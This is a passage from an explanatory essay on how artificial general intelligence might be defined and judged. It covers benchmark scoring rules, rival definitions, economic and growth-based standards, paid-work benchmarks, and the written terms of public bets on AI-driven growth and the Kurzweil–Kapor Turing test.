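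An ordinary average also lets high scores hide a low one. If the system's memory score fell from 14 to 1, its average would only fall from 72 to 69. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root, would fall from 59 to 35. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the ten domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues and combines them using a related rule that gives weak domains more influence on the total. This lowers GPT-5's overall score from 57 per cent to 24 per cent without any new testing. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, a single domain, drops from 70 per cent to 19 under a weighted geometric mean and to 5 under an unweighted one.

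An average score is useful for tracking progress because it rises with every improvement. A minimum score in each faculty fits better with the claim that a system can do whatever a person can, since skill at algebra doesn't make up for forgetting yesterday's instructions. But if that minimum were the human median, many capable adults would fail. Only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten faculties if human abilities were unrelated. More people would pass in practice, because the abilities are positively correlated.

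The answer also depends on whether the test includes tools. A model can make up for a poor memory by keeping a file of notes, much as a person can with a notebook. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they accept the awkward result that a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent.

### One claim under five families of definition

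In a 2026 study, Aguilera Briones made such a comparison by applying five families of existing definitions to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed the claim from arguments made between 2023 and 2025, and no single person had made it in those words.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
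|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at tasks | Can certify it, if evaluators accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Capability levels | Performance and breadth, as in Morris and colleagues | Not certified: "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | A full human profile, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Not certified: serious gaps, especially in memory |
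| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning, as in Chollet | Not certified: 24 per cent on the puzzles |

A sixth position, which holds that no single definition is possible or desirable, gives no verdict.

Aguilera Briones argues that the claim is appealing because it combines a lenient requirement, "many cognitive tasks", with the phrase "a well-educated adult", which suggests somebody without large gaps in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult as their reference but look at the whole profile of abilities, and the systems they tested fall short. A supporter of the claim can reply that the demanding definitions set the wrong threshold, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need a human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a different standard but says supporters should make it openly.

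One person chose, scored and applied the definitions. The author also tried a second way of grouping them and found the same mismatch, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for independent scorers. The families also rest on evidence about different systems: the "Emerging" verdict comes from a 2023 assessment of ChatGPT and its rivals, the psychometric verdict from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the puzzle result from competition entries. The different verdicts may therefore partly reflect differences between the systems. The study shows how changing the definition can change the answer, but it doesn't establish whether a model released in late 2026 would pass.

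### The case that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they first argue that general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every task, work like a human brain or exceed human ability, because no individual person meets the first two conditions and the other two have nothing to do with being general.

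Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation of the kind the Turing test covers. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They also say that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

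They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but Chollet is interested in what happens when the game changes, and the one-year player seems more likely to do well then.

Several critics deny that the tests measure generality. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that developers increasingly train systems on benchmarks or similar material, and that these systems do worse when conditions change slightly. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which now also responds to the *Nature* comment, add that a series of tests is only as valid as each test in it. A high score alone can't show whether a model has the ability being tested or was trained on similar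 questions.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that AGI had a broadly stable meaning, centred on flexibility in new situations, until recent writers weakened it. The 1997 paper that first used the term described AGI as rivalling the brain in complexity and speed and being usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, while the book that popularised the term required some self-understanding. Their list of AI's failings, such as difficulty with long tasks, also describes the models of early 2026, and such lists go out of date quickly.

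Other critics object to judging by behaviour at all. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a big enough table of stored answers could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent, so how a machine produced an answer is relevant evidence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and says that next-word prediction fully explains what a language model does, so there is no need to suppose intelligence as well. He would want to see behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain. No machine could provide that, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. Maudlin's point is more useful in practice, since testers can use unseen questions to help tell a stored answer from a worked-out one.

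A third group of replies concerns the definition, which Chen and colleagues base on a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that models lack bodies, they answer that requiring one is biased towards humans. Daniel Story, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, notes that their own definition is human-centred and that controlling movement is arguably one of the cognitive tasks it covers. Will Conner thinks Chen and colleagues dismiss autonomy too quickly. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question, but he finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that carries expectations of its own.

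Chen and colleagues are right that we judge other people's understanding without inspecting their brains. But a few test results are better evidence of a person's general ability than of a model's. Somebody who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation and work out how to refill an unfamiliar printer. A model that does equally well in the olympiad may lack those abilities, so its result is poor evidence of them. Their argument is strong if AGI means expert performance in many fields and much weaker if it means having no large gaps in ability.

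### Why disagreement can grow as systems improve

This unevenness, or jaggedness, is much of the reason the definitions give different answers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that if AI had advanced smoothly, say from preschooler to secondary school student to PhD graduate, it would have met the rival definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Because AI is jagged, it may meet one definition years before another.

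In the February 2026 post *AGI is Here*, a writer who codes with AI every day called the newest models "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks. One reader replied that the models were best at coding and much less competent elsewhere. The writer attributed the remaining failures, such as not being able to make a sandwich, to the harness. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, doubts this kind of explanation in general, because some of the gaps look like missing skills. A programmer and a manager can therefore use the same model and disagree about how general it is.

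Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow, a vague term was enough, and the differences between definitions did no harm. Now the best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person may use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner would rather name specific developments, such as the full automation of AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

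The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as a destination for a driver. The name is enough direction from the other side of the country, but a driver who has reached the region needs to know which town to head for. A commenter on *AGI is Here* answers that a strict definition would end the confusion: a system isn't AGI if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Another predicts that a few trivial failures would remain and that people would be tempted to overlook them. People would then have to argue about which failures are trivial.

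The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to expect such disputes to last. Competent people keep disagreeing over what he called "essentially contested concepts", mostly in politics, art and morality, because the words for them evaluate as well as describe. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" fits much of that description, since calling something intelligent is partly praise, but does not claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions.

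Gallie's account and the cloud have different implications. If people only mean different things, they can settle the problem by defining their terms. If they disagree about which abilities deserve the name, agreed definitions will only make the disagreement clearer. Better evidence can still narrow the dispute in practice. Few people would argue about the median if a system passed every standard in this section by a wide margin, which is the point of the AI Futures Project's comparison with a jumbo jet. Disagreement may therefore be greatest while systems pass some standards and fail others.

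### The charge that critics keep raising the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often suspect their critics of bad faith. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, and Scientific American accuses people of this in the title of *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and contributed to both of its frameworks, has said that some critics now set a standard so high that most humans wouldn't meet it.

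Marcus, in *no virginia agi is not imminent*, replies that enthusiasts are the ones lowering the bar. He says that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. Legg has a point here, because this standard is sensible for a calculator, but as a condition for AGI it is stricter than Marcus's own 2022 definition. That definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, required reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

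The charge fits the Turing test less well. Critics objected to its gullible judges long before a machine passed, so they can't have invented the objection to deny the machine's success.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are an example of a standard that was raised openly. Chollet's team replaced the first version after systems had beaten it by using more computing power, which was not the ability the team wanted to measure. They announced the change, gave the new test its own version number and applied it only to later results, so earlier results still stood. The drawback is that scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

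Raising the bar is legitimate when the critic can point to a fault in the test that would matter whether a person or a machine had passed it. Examples are leaked questions and a system that passes but then fails at the work the test was supposed to predict. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever raises the bar should apply the new threshold to future results, record what changed and keep older results interpretable. The same conditions should apply to lowering the bar, including when someone drops a requirement because the latest model can't meet it.

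It is easier to check whether people have changed their standards if they wrote them down in advance. *AGI is Here* relies on what its author would "probably" have said in 2018, which readers can't verify. Marcus published five tasks in 2022, including understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. The list may not be a good definition of AGI, as Morris and colleagues point out, but it lets anyone see whether he later asks for more.

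## Standards based on effects in the world

Marcus's five tasks, like the tests before them, show what a system can do when given a problem. Other people prefer to judge AI by what happens when it is used in the economy: whether an employer keeps using it, whether it does most of the paid work, or whether the economy grows several times faster. Some of these proposals still concern ability, because they specify what AI could do in the economy rather than what it is doing.

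### Whether a machine can do a job

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his 22 sample jobs, which include programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. At least eight need hands, so a language model without a robot body couldn't pass however well it reasoned. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and he answered that human-level AI should be able to do all of these jobs because humans do them.

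Humans collectively do all of these jobs, but no single person does. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that this makes the test a little unfair, but argues that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to learn many trades quickly. It also suggests listing economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driving licence. Examiners would observe the result, and no employer would have to take part.

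The list needs to be long because engineers can often automate one job by a method that doesn't carry over to others. MIRI's example is Google's driverless car. An AI researcher in the 1960s might have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, but Google made the problem easier by first mapping almost every road in the country.

In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast transcript, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann describes an "economic Turing test", which he says he didn't invent. An employer contracts an agent for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer chooses to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. Mann extends the test to a basket of jobs, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. He says AI would be transformative once it could pass for about half of all jobs, weighted by money, though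 he adds that the exact figure doesn't matter much.

An employer can learn far more about an agent from three months of work than from five minutes of chat, including whether it remembers instructions, recovers from its mistakes and copes with an awkward customer. But if the employer must not know that the agent is a machine, the test requires the kind of disguise that critics disliked in Turing's game, and it only suits jobs that people can do remotely. In an open trial, the employer might keep a machine that works worse than a person because it costs a tenth as much, or reject a better one because customers dislike it. Whoever runs the test therefore has to set the price the employer pays for the machine.

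Nilsson counts jobs and Mann counts money, so their measures can give very different results. Suppose an economy has ten equally common jobs and AI can do six of them, but those six account for only 30 per cent of wages. AI would score 60 per cent by Nilsson's measure and 30 per cent by Mann's.

Both tests compare a machine with a worker in an existing job. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did. Human-level tests may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a system will be. For example, online booking took a lot of work away from travel agents, although no booking website could have passed a three-month trial as a travel agent.

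### Most of the work in an economy

The definition in OpenAI's Charter covers the whole economy rather than single jobs. It requires autonomous systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying how to measure this or who should judge it. If it describes the actual economy, statistical agencies are the natural observers, but they would need to know how much work machines do on their own and whether the machines do it better than people.

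Current statistics don't directly measure AI's effects on work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table of how exposed each occupation is to AI, with separate figures for work that AI could assist with in theory and work for which there is evidence of AI use. Even the second set isn't based on direct observation of whether people in an occupation used AI on the job, and the agency warns that exposure doesn't imply job losses or productivity gains.

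The word "most" is also hard to apply because the work people do changes. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. In rich countries machines now do most of what those people did, but nobody considers those machines AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe humans as a moving target because once machines make a task cheap, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are paid for at the time, AI could take over one job after another for decades without ever doing most of it.

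Mann's basket of jobs has the same problem. Statisticians update the inflation basket as people's purchases change, but a tester who updated the basket of jobs would keep removing the ones that machines had taken over. A basket fixed in a stated year solves this, but it then includes some jobs that nobody does any more.

Along with its definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise depends on a forecast about another developer's system, because by the time labour statistics showed machines doing most of the work, it would be too late to stop competing. The Charter also predicts broad effects on society before AGI, so OpenAI can't have regarded large effects as sufficient for AGI. According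 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

### Growth on the scale of the industrial revolution

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would use economic growth as the standard. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called companies' own claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 per cent. National statistical offices would supply the data, and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund would combine it into a world figure.

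In the same answer Nadella also mentioned 7 per cent, and 5 per cent after inflation for the developed world. These thresholds are very different, since an economy doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent growth and in about seven at 10 per cent. His baseline is also doubtful, because he suggested that the developed world was growing at 2 per cent, or roughly zero after inflation, but the usual figure of about 2 per cent is already adjusted for inflation.

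Nadella asked for "Industrial Revolution type of growth", and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* repeats the claim that growth reached 5 to 10 per cent in that period. Narayanan and Kapoor put the average below 3 per cent a year and say the growth was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. If they are right, a standard of 10 per cent world growth would require much faster growth than the Industrial Revolution produced.

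Transformative AI is the broadest standard. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. No official statistic measures such a transition, so historians would have to judge it, perhaps a generation later. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* adds that the effects may come through state power or international security as well as the economy. Because only the effects count, a system with large gaps in its abilities could qualify. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI-based surveillance or weaponry that becomes the main cause of such a transition.

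People have struggled to apply the definition. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered it understandably misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra each tried to make it more exact. Karnofsky's post also gives a detailed definition, one part of which is met by AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. This threshold is close to Mann's, and naming the year keeps it fixed. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used growth instead. Her 2020 forecast defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, or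 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than four years.

Cotra, Karnofsky and Mann all describe the effects AI would have if nothing prevented them. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, and Karnofsky's wage threshold refers to tasks that AI is "capable of" doing. Mann introduces his test as a way to see whether AI is objectively transforming society, but its threshold is passed when machines could win the jobs, before slow-moving institutions have reacted.

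### The case for judging by effects

A developer can train a model on questions like those in an exam, but can't train it on world output in a comparable way. World output rises only when many firms make more of what people want to buy. An employer's decision to keep a worker after a trial is also more informative than a grader's opinion, because the employer is spending money.

Standards based on effects also measure what most people care about. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog amistrongeryet, says the key question about AI is no longer whether it can think but whether it can "hold down a job". Someone worried about their wages, for example, has little reason to care about a model's score on grid puzzles.

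The narrower standards are easier to manipulate than the wider ones. A developer could win job trials by selling its agent at a loss, and accounting choices can affect when a company reaches a profit target such as the $100 billion in OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft. Nobody can fake a decade of 10 per cent growth in the same way, but wider effects have more possible causes, so it is harder to show that AI produced them. The British economy grew by more than 7 per cent in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic, and would have met one of Nadella's figures without any help from AI. Anyone setting a growth standard therefore has to specify how long the growth must last and how to determine its cause.

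Effects on jobs are also hard to attribute to AI. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Its model implies that an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 per cent fewer workers than its earlier trend predicted. The department says this is not definitive evidence of job losses from AI, partly because the finding depends on some of its modelling choices. A standard such as "AI has replaced 5 per cent of jobs" would therefore be very hard to settle, though a much larger effect would leave less room for doubt.

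### No single system can meet the standard

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the Charter's definition describes the state of the world and not a system. Such a standard can still be useful, since inflation also describes the state of the world and governments act on it every month. But it can't be used to decide whether a particular new model is AGI, which is what people usually ask. If growth rose to 10 per cent, the cause would be thousands of products built on many models, and no one could say which of them was AGI. It would also be wrong to conclude that GPT-6 Astra is not AGI because the economy looked the same a month after its release.

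Mann's trial partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, that nobody can build a convincing replica of a workplace, because the trial uses a real job and needs only one willing employer. But willing employers aren't typical. They probably have well-organised records, tolerant customers and work in which mistakes do little harm, so a success there may not carry over to a hospital.

### When the law says no

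Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential because deployment faces legal and ethical limits. Nilsson had reached a similar position. According to MIRI, he first wrote that programs must be able to perform people's jobs, then said it was enough to test whether people could automate those jobs, even if they hadn't done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

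Suppose the threshold is "most tasks", meaning more than half of the tasks in an economy. A system can do 60 per cent of them as well as the people who do them now, but the law permits it to do only 10 per cent.

| Case | Tasks it can do | Tasks it may do | Judged by potential | Most it could actually be doing | Judged by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable system, strict law | 60% | 10% | Pass | 10% | Fail |
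| Same system, relaxed law | 60% | 70% | Pass | 60% | Pass, if firms use it fully |
| Weak system, strict law | 10% | 10% | Fail | 10% | Fail |

The first two rows describe the same system, but a vote in parliament can change whether it meets a standard based on effects. The first and third rows describe very different systems that could have the same effect. Someone who sees AI doing 10 per cent of the tasks can't tell which of these two systems is responsible, although they call for different plans. A change in the law could quickly cause a large change in employment if the system is capable, but would cause none if it is weak.

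The figures in the fifth column are upper limits. If permission were equally common among tasks the system can do and tasks it can't, the system would be doing 6 per cent of all tasks. If firms used it for only half of those, it would be doing 3 per cent. Cost can also change whether the system meets the standard when judged by its potential. If a third of the tasks it can do cost more by machine than by hand, it could do only 40 per cent of all tasks at a competitive price. It would then fail a version of the standard that requires roughly human cost, as Karnofsky's does.

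Potential is the better basis for judging a system, but not every restriction on a system is unrelated to its ability, because some rules exist to guard against its mistakes. If a regulator requires a doctor to check each diagnosis because the software misses one tumour in twenty, the rule is evidence about the software's ability. A tester can ask whether a restriction would still make sense for a machine that had proved as reliable as a licensed person. A rule that jurors must be human would, so the tester could leave jury service out of the count.

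Even specialists can confuse what AI could do with what has been deployed. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the second estimate also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap therefore probably has more to do with wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

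### Growth that comes late, or doesn't show

A growth standard can also be met too late for anyone to act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the most important date for people trying to prevent a catastrophe is when they lose the ability to affect the outcome. That could happen before growth accelerates. For example, if a few people used AI to seize power, that year's economic statistics might look ordinary.

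Nadella can't wait for his own marker, because he has to decide how many data centres to build years before any change in world growth. Patel told him that 10 per cent growth would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and asked why Microsoft was then spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to meet at some point, and that he watches what customers pay to run AI models, which is an earlier and narrower signal. Investors may react even earlier, for instance through interest rates.

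Economic growth also might not reflect the change. As Toner understands it, some of the people who have thought hardest about this expect huge transformations that needn't produce crazy-looking economic figures. She finds energy use more helpful, and suggests "civilization's energy output is 10x-ing every year" as a vivid milestone.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that everything people buy requires two kinds of work in equal amounts, and that AI takes over one kind completely at almost no cost. The displaced workers all move to the other kind, which now limits output. Twice as many people are doing it, so output doubles, but it can't rise again until somebody speeds up that work. If the doubling takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, so an economy that was growing at 2 per cent would grow at about 5.6 per cent. If it takes ten years,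 growth is about 9.3 per cent. In both cases AI would have automated half of all work, enough to meet Mann's threshold, and growth would still be below 10 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of limit, since they think the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth. They still defend growth as a measure, saying that a qualitative change in its rate is a good proxy for the fundamental economic changes people care about. Their account of the internet makes that harder to accept. They say the internet barely affected GDP, yet it changed how people shop, work and find things out, so anyone judging by growth would have to conclude that nothing fundamental had happened.

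Energy use also has weaknesses as a measure. Utilities and energy agencies already track it, but it rises when companies build data centres that prove useless and falls when engineers make chips more efficient. A tenfold rise in one year would be convincing evidence of a radical change, but few people would still doubt the change by then. Toner's milestone is therefore more useful for describing what a radical change would mean than for detecting one early.

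A finance ministry that wants to know whether tax revenue will grow faster can reasonably use GDP, since tax revenue depends on it. GDP's lateness matters less for this purpose.

### Tests on paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 are meant to combine the relevance of real work with the speed of a test. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases.

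The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. They gave AI agents the same brief and files, and evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index launched, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects.

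Those scores show how much results depend on the choice of work, but they come from models much older than GPT-6 Astra, so they are no guide to what the best systems could do in October 2026. Both benchmarks used realistic paid work and appeared within weeks of each other, yet GDPval could support a headline that machines match professionals, while the freelance benchmark could support one that they fail at nearly everything. GDPval's tasks were shorter and had clearer instructions. The freelance projects typically took a person many hours and often required several kinds of file to fit together, so one serious fault could make the whole project useless. Scoring by client acceptance also counts an animation that is nine-tenths right as a failure, as a paying client might.

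Both are still tests of capability, even though the work is realistic. The clients had already paid a person, and nobody lost or gained a job because of the agent's attempt. The agent didn't have to find the client, negotiate the price or answer for a mistake six months later, and no law or professional body restricted it. The testers also chose work that they could package as files and grade afterwards, which excludes jobs on Nilsson's list such as dishwasher and home health aide.

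Packaging the work this way lets a tester score a model soon after its release, but it also gives up some of the protection that economic standards offer against training to the test. A developer can hire professionals to write thousands of similar briefs and train a model on them. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of their release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. If the same agents sold their work openly to new clients who were free to refuse it, the payments would be a public effect, though a small one. The developer would also have to satisfy people whose requests it had not seen in advance.

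## Writing a standard that can be settled later

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came with scoring rules, but nobody can score "explosive growth" or "human-level AI" until someone defines what would count. Anyone who wants to bet on such a milestone, or put it in a contract, needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for what evidence settles the question. A complete criterion specifies the measure, the threshold, the deadline, the data source, how to treat revisions to the data, and who rules on disputes.

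### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026 five people negotiated such a criterion publicly on the social network X, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American output per person rises fast enough, and otherwise the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win.

| Item | What they agreed |
|---|---|
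| Measure | US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, by quarter |
| Threshold | At least 15% above the earlier peak, which is the highest figure for any quarter up to a year before |
| Deadline | The last quarter of 2033 |
| Source | The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) |
| Revisions | Later revisions can't reopen the bet once it has settled |
| Arbiter | A neutral third party, whom they have yet to choose |

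The bet's title refers to AI-driven growth, but MacAskill's side doesn't have to show that AI caused the growth. This avoids an argument about the cause, and leaving out the requirement matters little because it is hard to think of anything else that could make the American economy grow so fast by 2033.

The bet depends on the fastest year of growth rather than the total change, so steady growth of 10 per cent a year would not win it for MacAskill's side. When an economy grows steadily, its earlier peak is always the figure from exactly a year before, so every quarter would be 10 per cent above the peak and none would be 15 per cent above it. If that growth, the rate Nadella named as his marker for the world, lasted from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, US output per person would rise by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, and Moll and Ho would still win. One year of 15 per cent growth and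 six years of 2 per cent would make Americans only about 30 per cent richer, but MacAskill's side would win.

The threshold is also lower than researchers' usual meaning of "explosive". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the word to mean world output above 130 per cent of its earlier peak, or growth of more than 30 per cent in a year. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on Bet On It, describes two earlier bets that use the same figure with a deadline of 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan, who took the sceptical side of one of them against Matthew Barnett, asks there how world output is supposed to "more than double in a year", though the terms of his bet require much less. He may have read "130 per cent of" the old peak as "130 per cent more than" it, a mistake that a worked example in the terms would have prevented.

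Three clauses cover cases where the figures could mislead. The first excludes a rebound from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 96 a year later. That is growth of 20 per cent, but it doesn't count because output is still 4 per cent below its peak. The clause also delays recognition of a real boom that follows a recession, because output must first regain its old peak. If output fell from 100 to 90 and then grew by 20 per cent a year, it would be only 8 per cent above the old peak after one year and would pass the threshold about six months later. That delay matters only if the boom begins close to the deadline.

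The second clause counts only human beings in the population. Without it, a change in official statistics could hide the growth. In a country of 350 million people, output might rise by 20 per cent just as statisticians began counting 70 million AI systems as residents. The official population would also rise by 20 per cent, so output per head would appear unchanged.

The third clause covers results near the threshold. BEA publishes a first estimate for each quarter and then revises it, so if a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the third estimate. A release showing 15.6 per cent settles the bet at once, even if BEA later reduces the figure to 14.9. Under this wording, revisions slightly favour the fast-growth side, because that side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, while the other side has to wait until early 2034 to win.

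The arbiter term is the weakest, because the parties would have to agree on a neutral person after they already disagreed about the result. They have also put no money aside, so payment depends on their honour and reputations. Neither gap matters much while BEA keeps publishing the series, since anyone can look up the answer.

### What the odds imply

The fast-growth side staked $60,000 in total and the other side $240,000, so each dollar staked on fast growth can win four. If p is the probability of fast growth, the expected gain on a one-dollar stake is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. This is zero when p is one fifth, so the bet's "implied probability" is 20 per cent. The bet makes sense for MacAskill's side if they think the probability is higher than that and for Moll's side if they think it is lower, so 20 per cent need not be anyone's own estimate. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive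 AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in a boom as in an ordinary year. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but extra money usually matters less to people who have become richer. If a winner would value a dollar half as much in a boom, the break-even point rises to 33 per cent, where 2p equals 1 − p. Caplan and Barnett staked shares in the American stock market instead of cash, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on what the charity could do with the money by then.

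### A test that somebody has to hold

The growth bet can be settled with figures that a government agency would publish anyway, but the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor requires an experiment that nobody would otherwise run. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a demanding version of the imitation game before the end of 2029, under rules he set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

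Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

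A computer could therefore convince two judges that it is human and still fail if they found two of the people more human. The second condition keeps a computer from passing only because the judges are generous.

The rules don't say how many of the trials in a session the computer must pass. If it had a one-in-four chance of passing each of three independent trials, it would have a 58 per cent chance of passing at least one but less than a 2 per cent chance of passing all three. A committee with one member for each bettor and a third who holds a middle position will have to settle this. The committee also has to interpret the definition of "human", which excludes people who have enhanced their intelligence with a machine, including an external computer. Most people easily met this definition in 2002, but on a strict reading it might now exclude anyone who works with a chatbot.

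The bet is still open, even though GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in five-minute games. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* points out that the only test that counts is one arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet. The foundation will hold a final session in 2029. Kurzweil can ask for an earlier one but has to find the money for it, so a computer might be able to pass years before anyone holds the test.

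In October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of being right on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*. Forecasters were less confident that an AI would pass a harder test by then. For Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the median date was May 2029, but a quarter of the probability lay after October 2033, so the chance of a pass before 2030 was less than 75 per cent. Only 175 people answered that question, so the difference may come from who took part as well as from the words "informed" and "adversarial".

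### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

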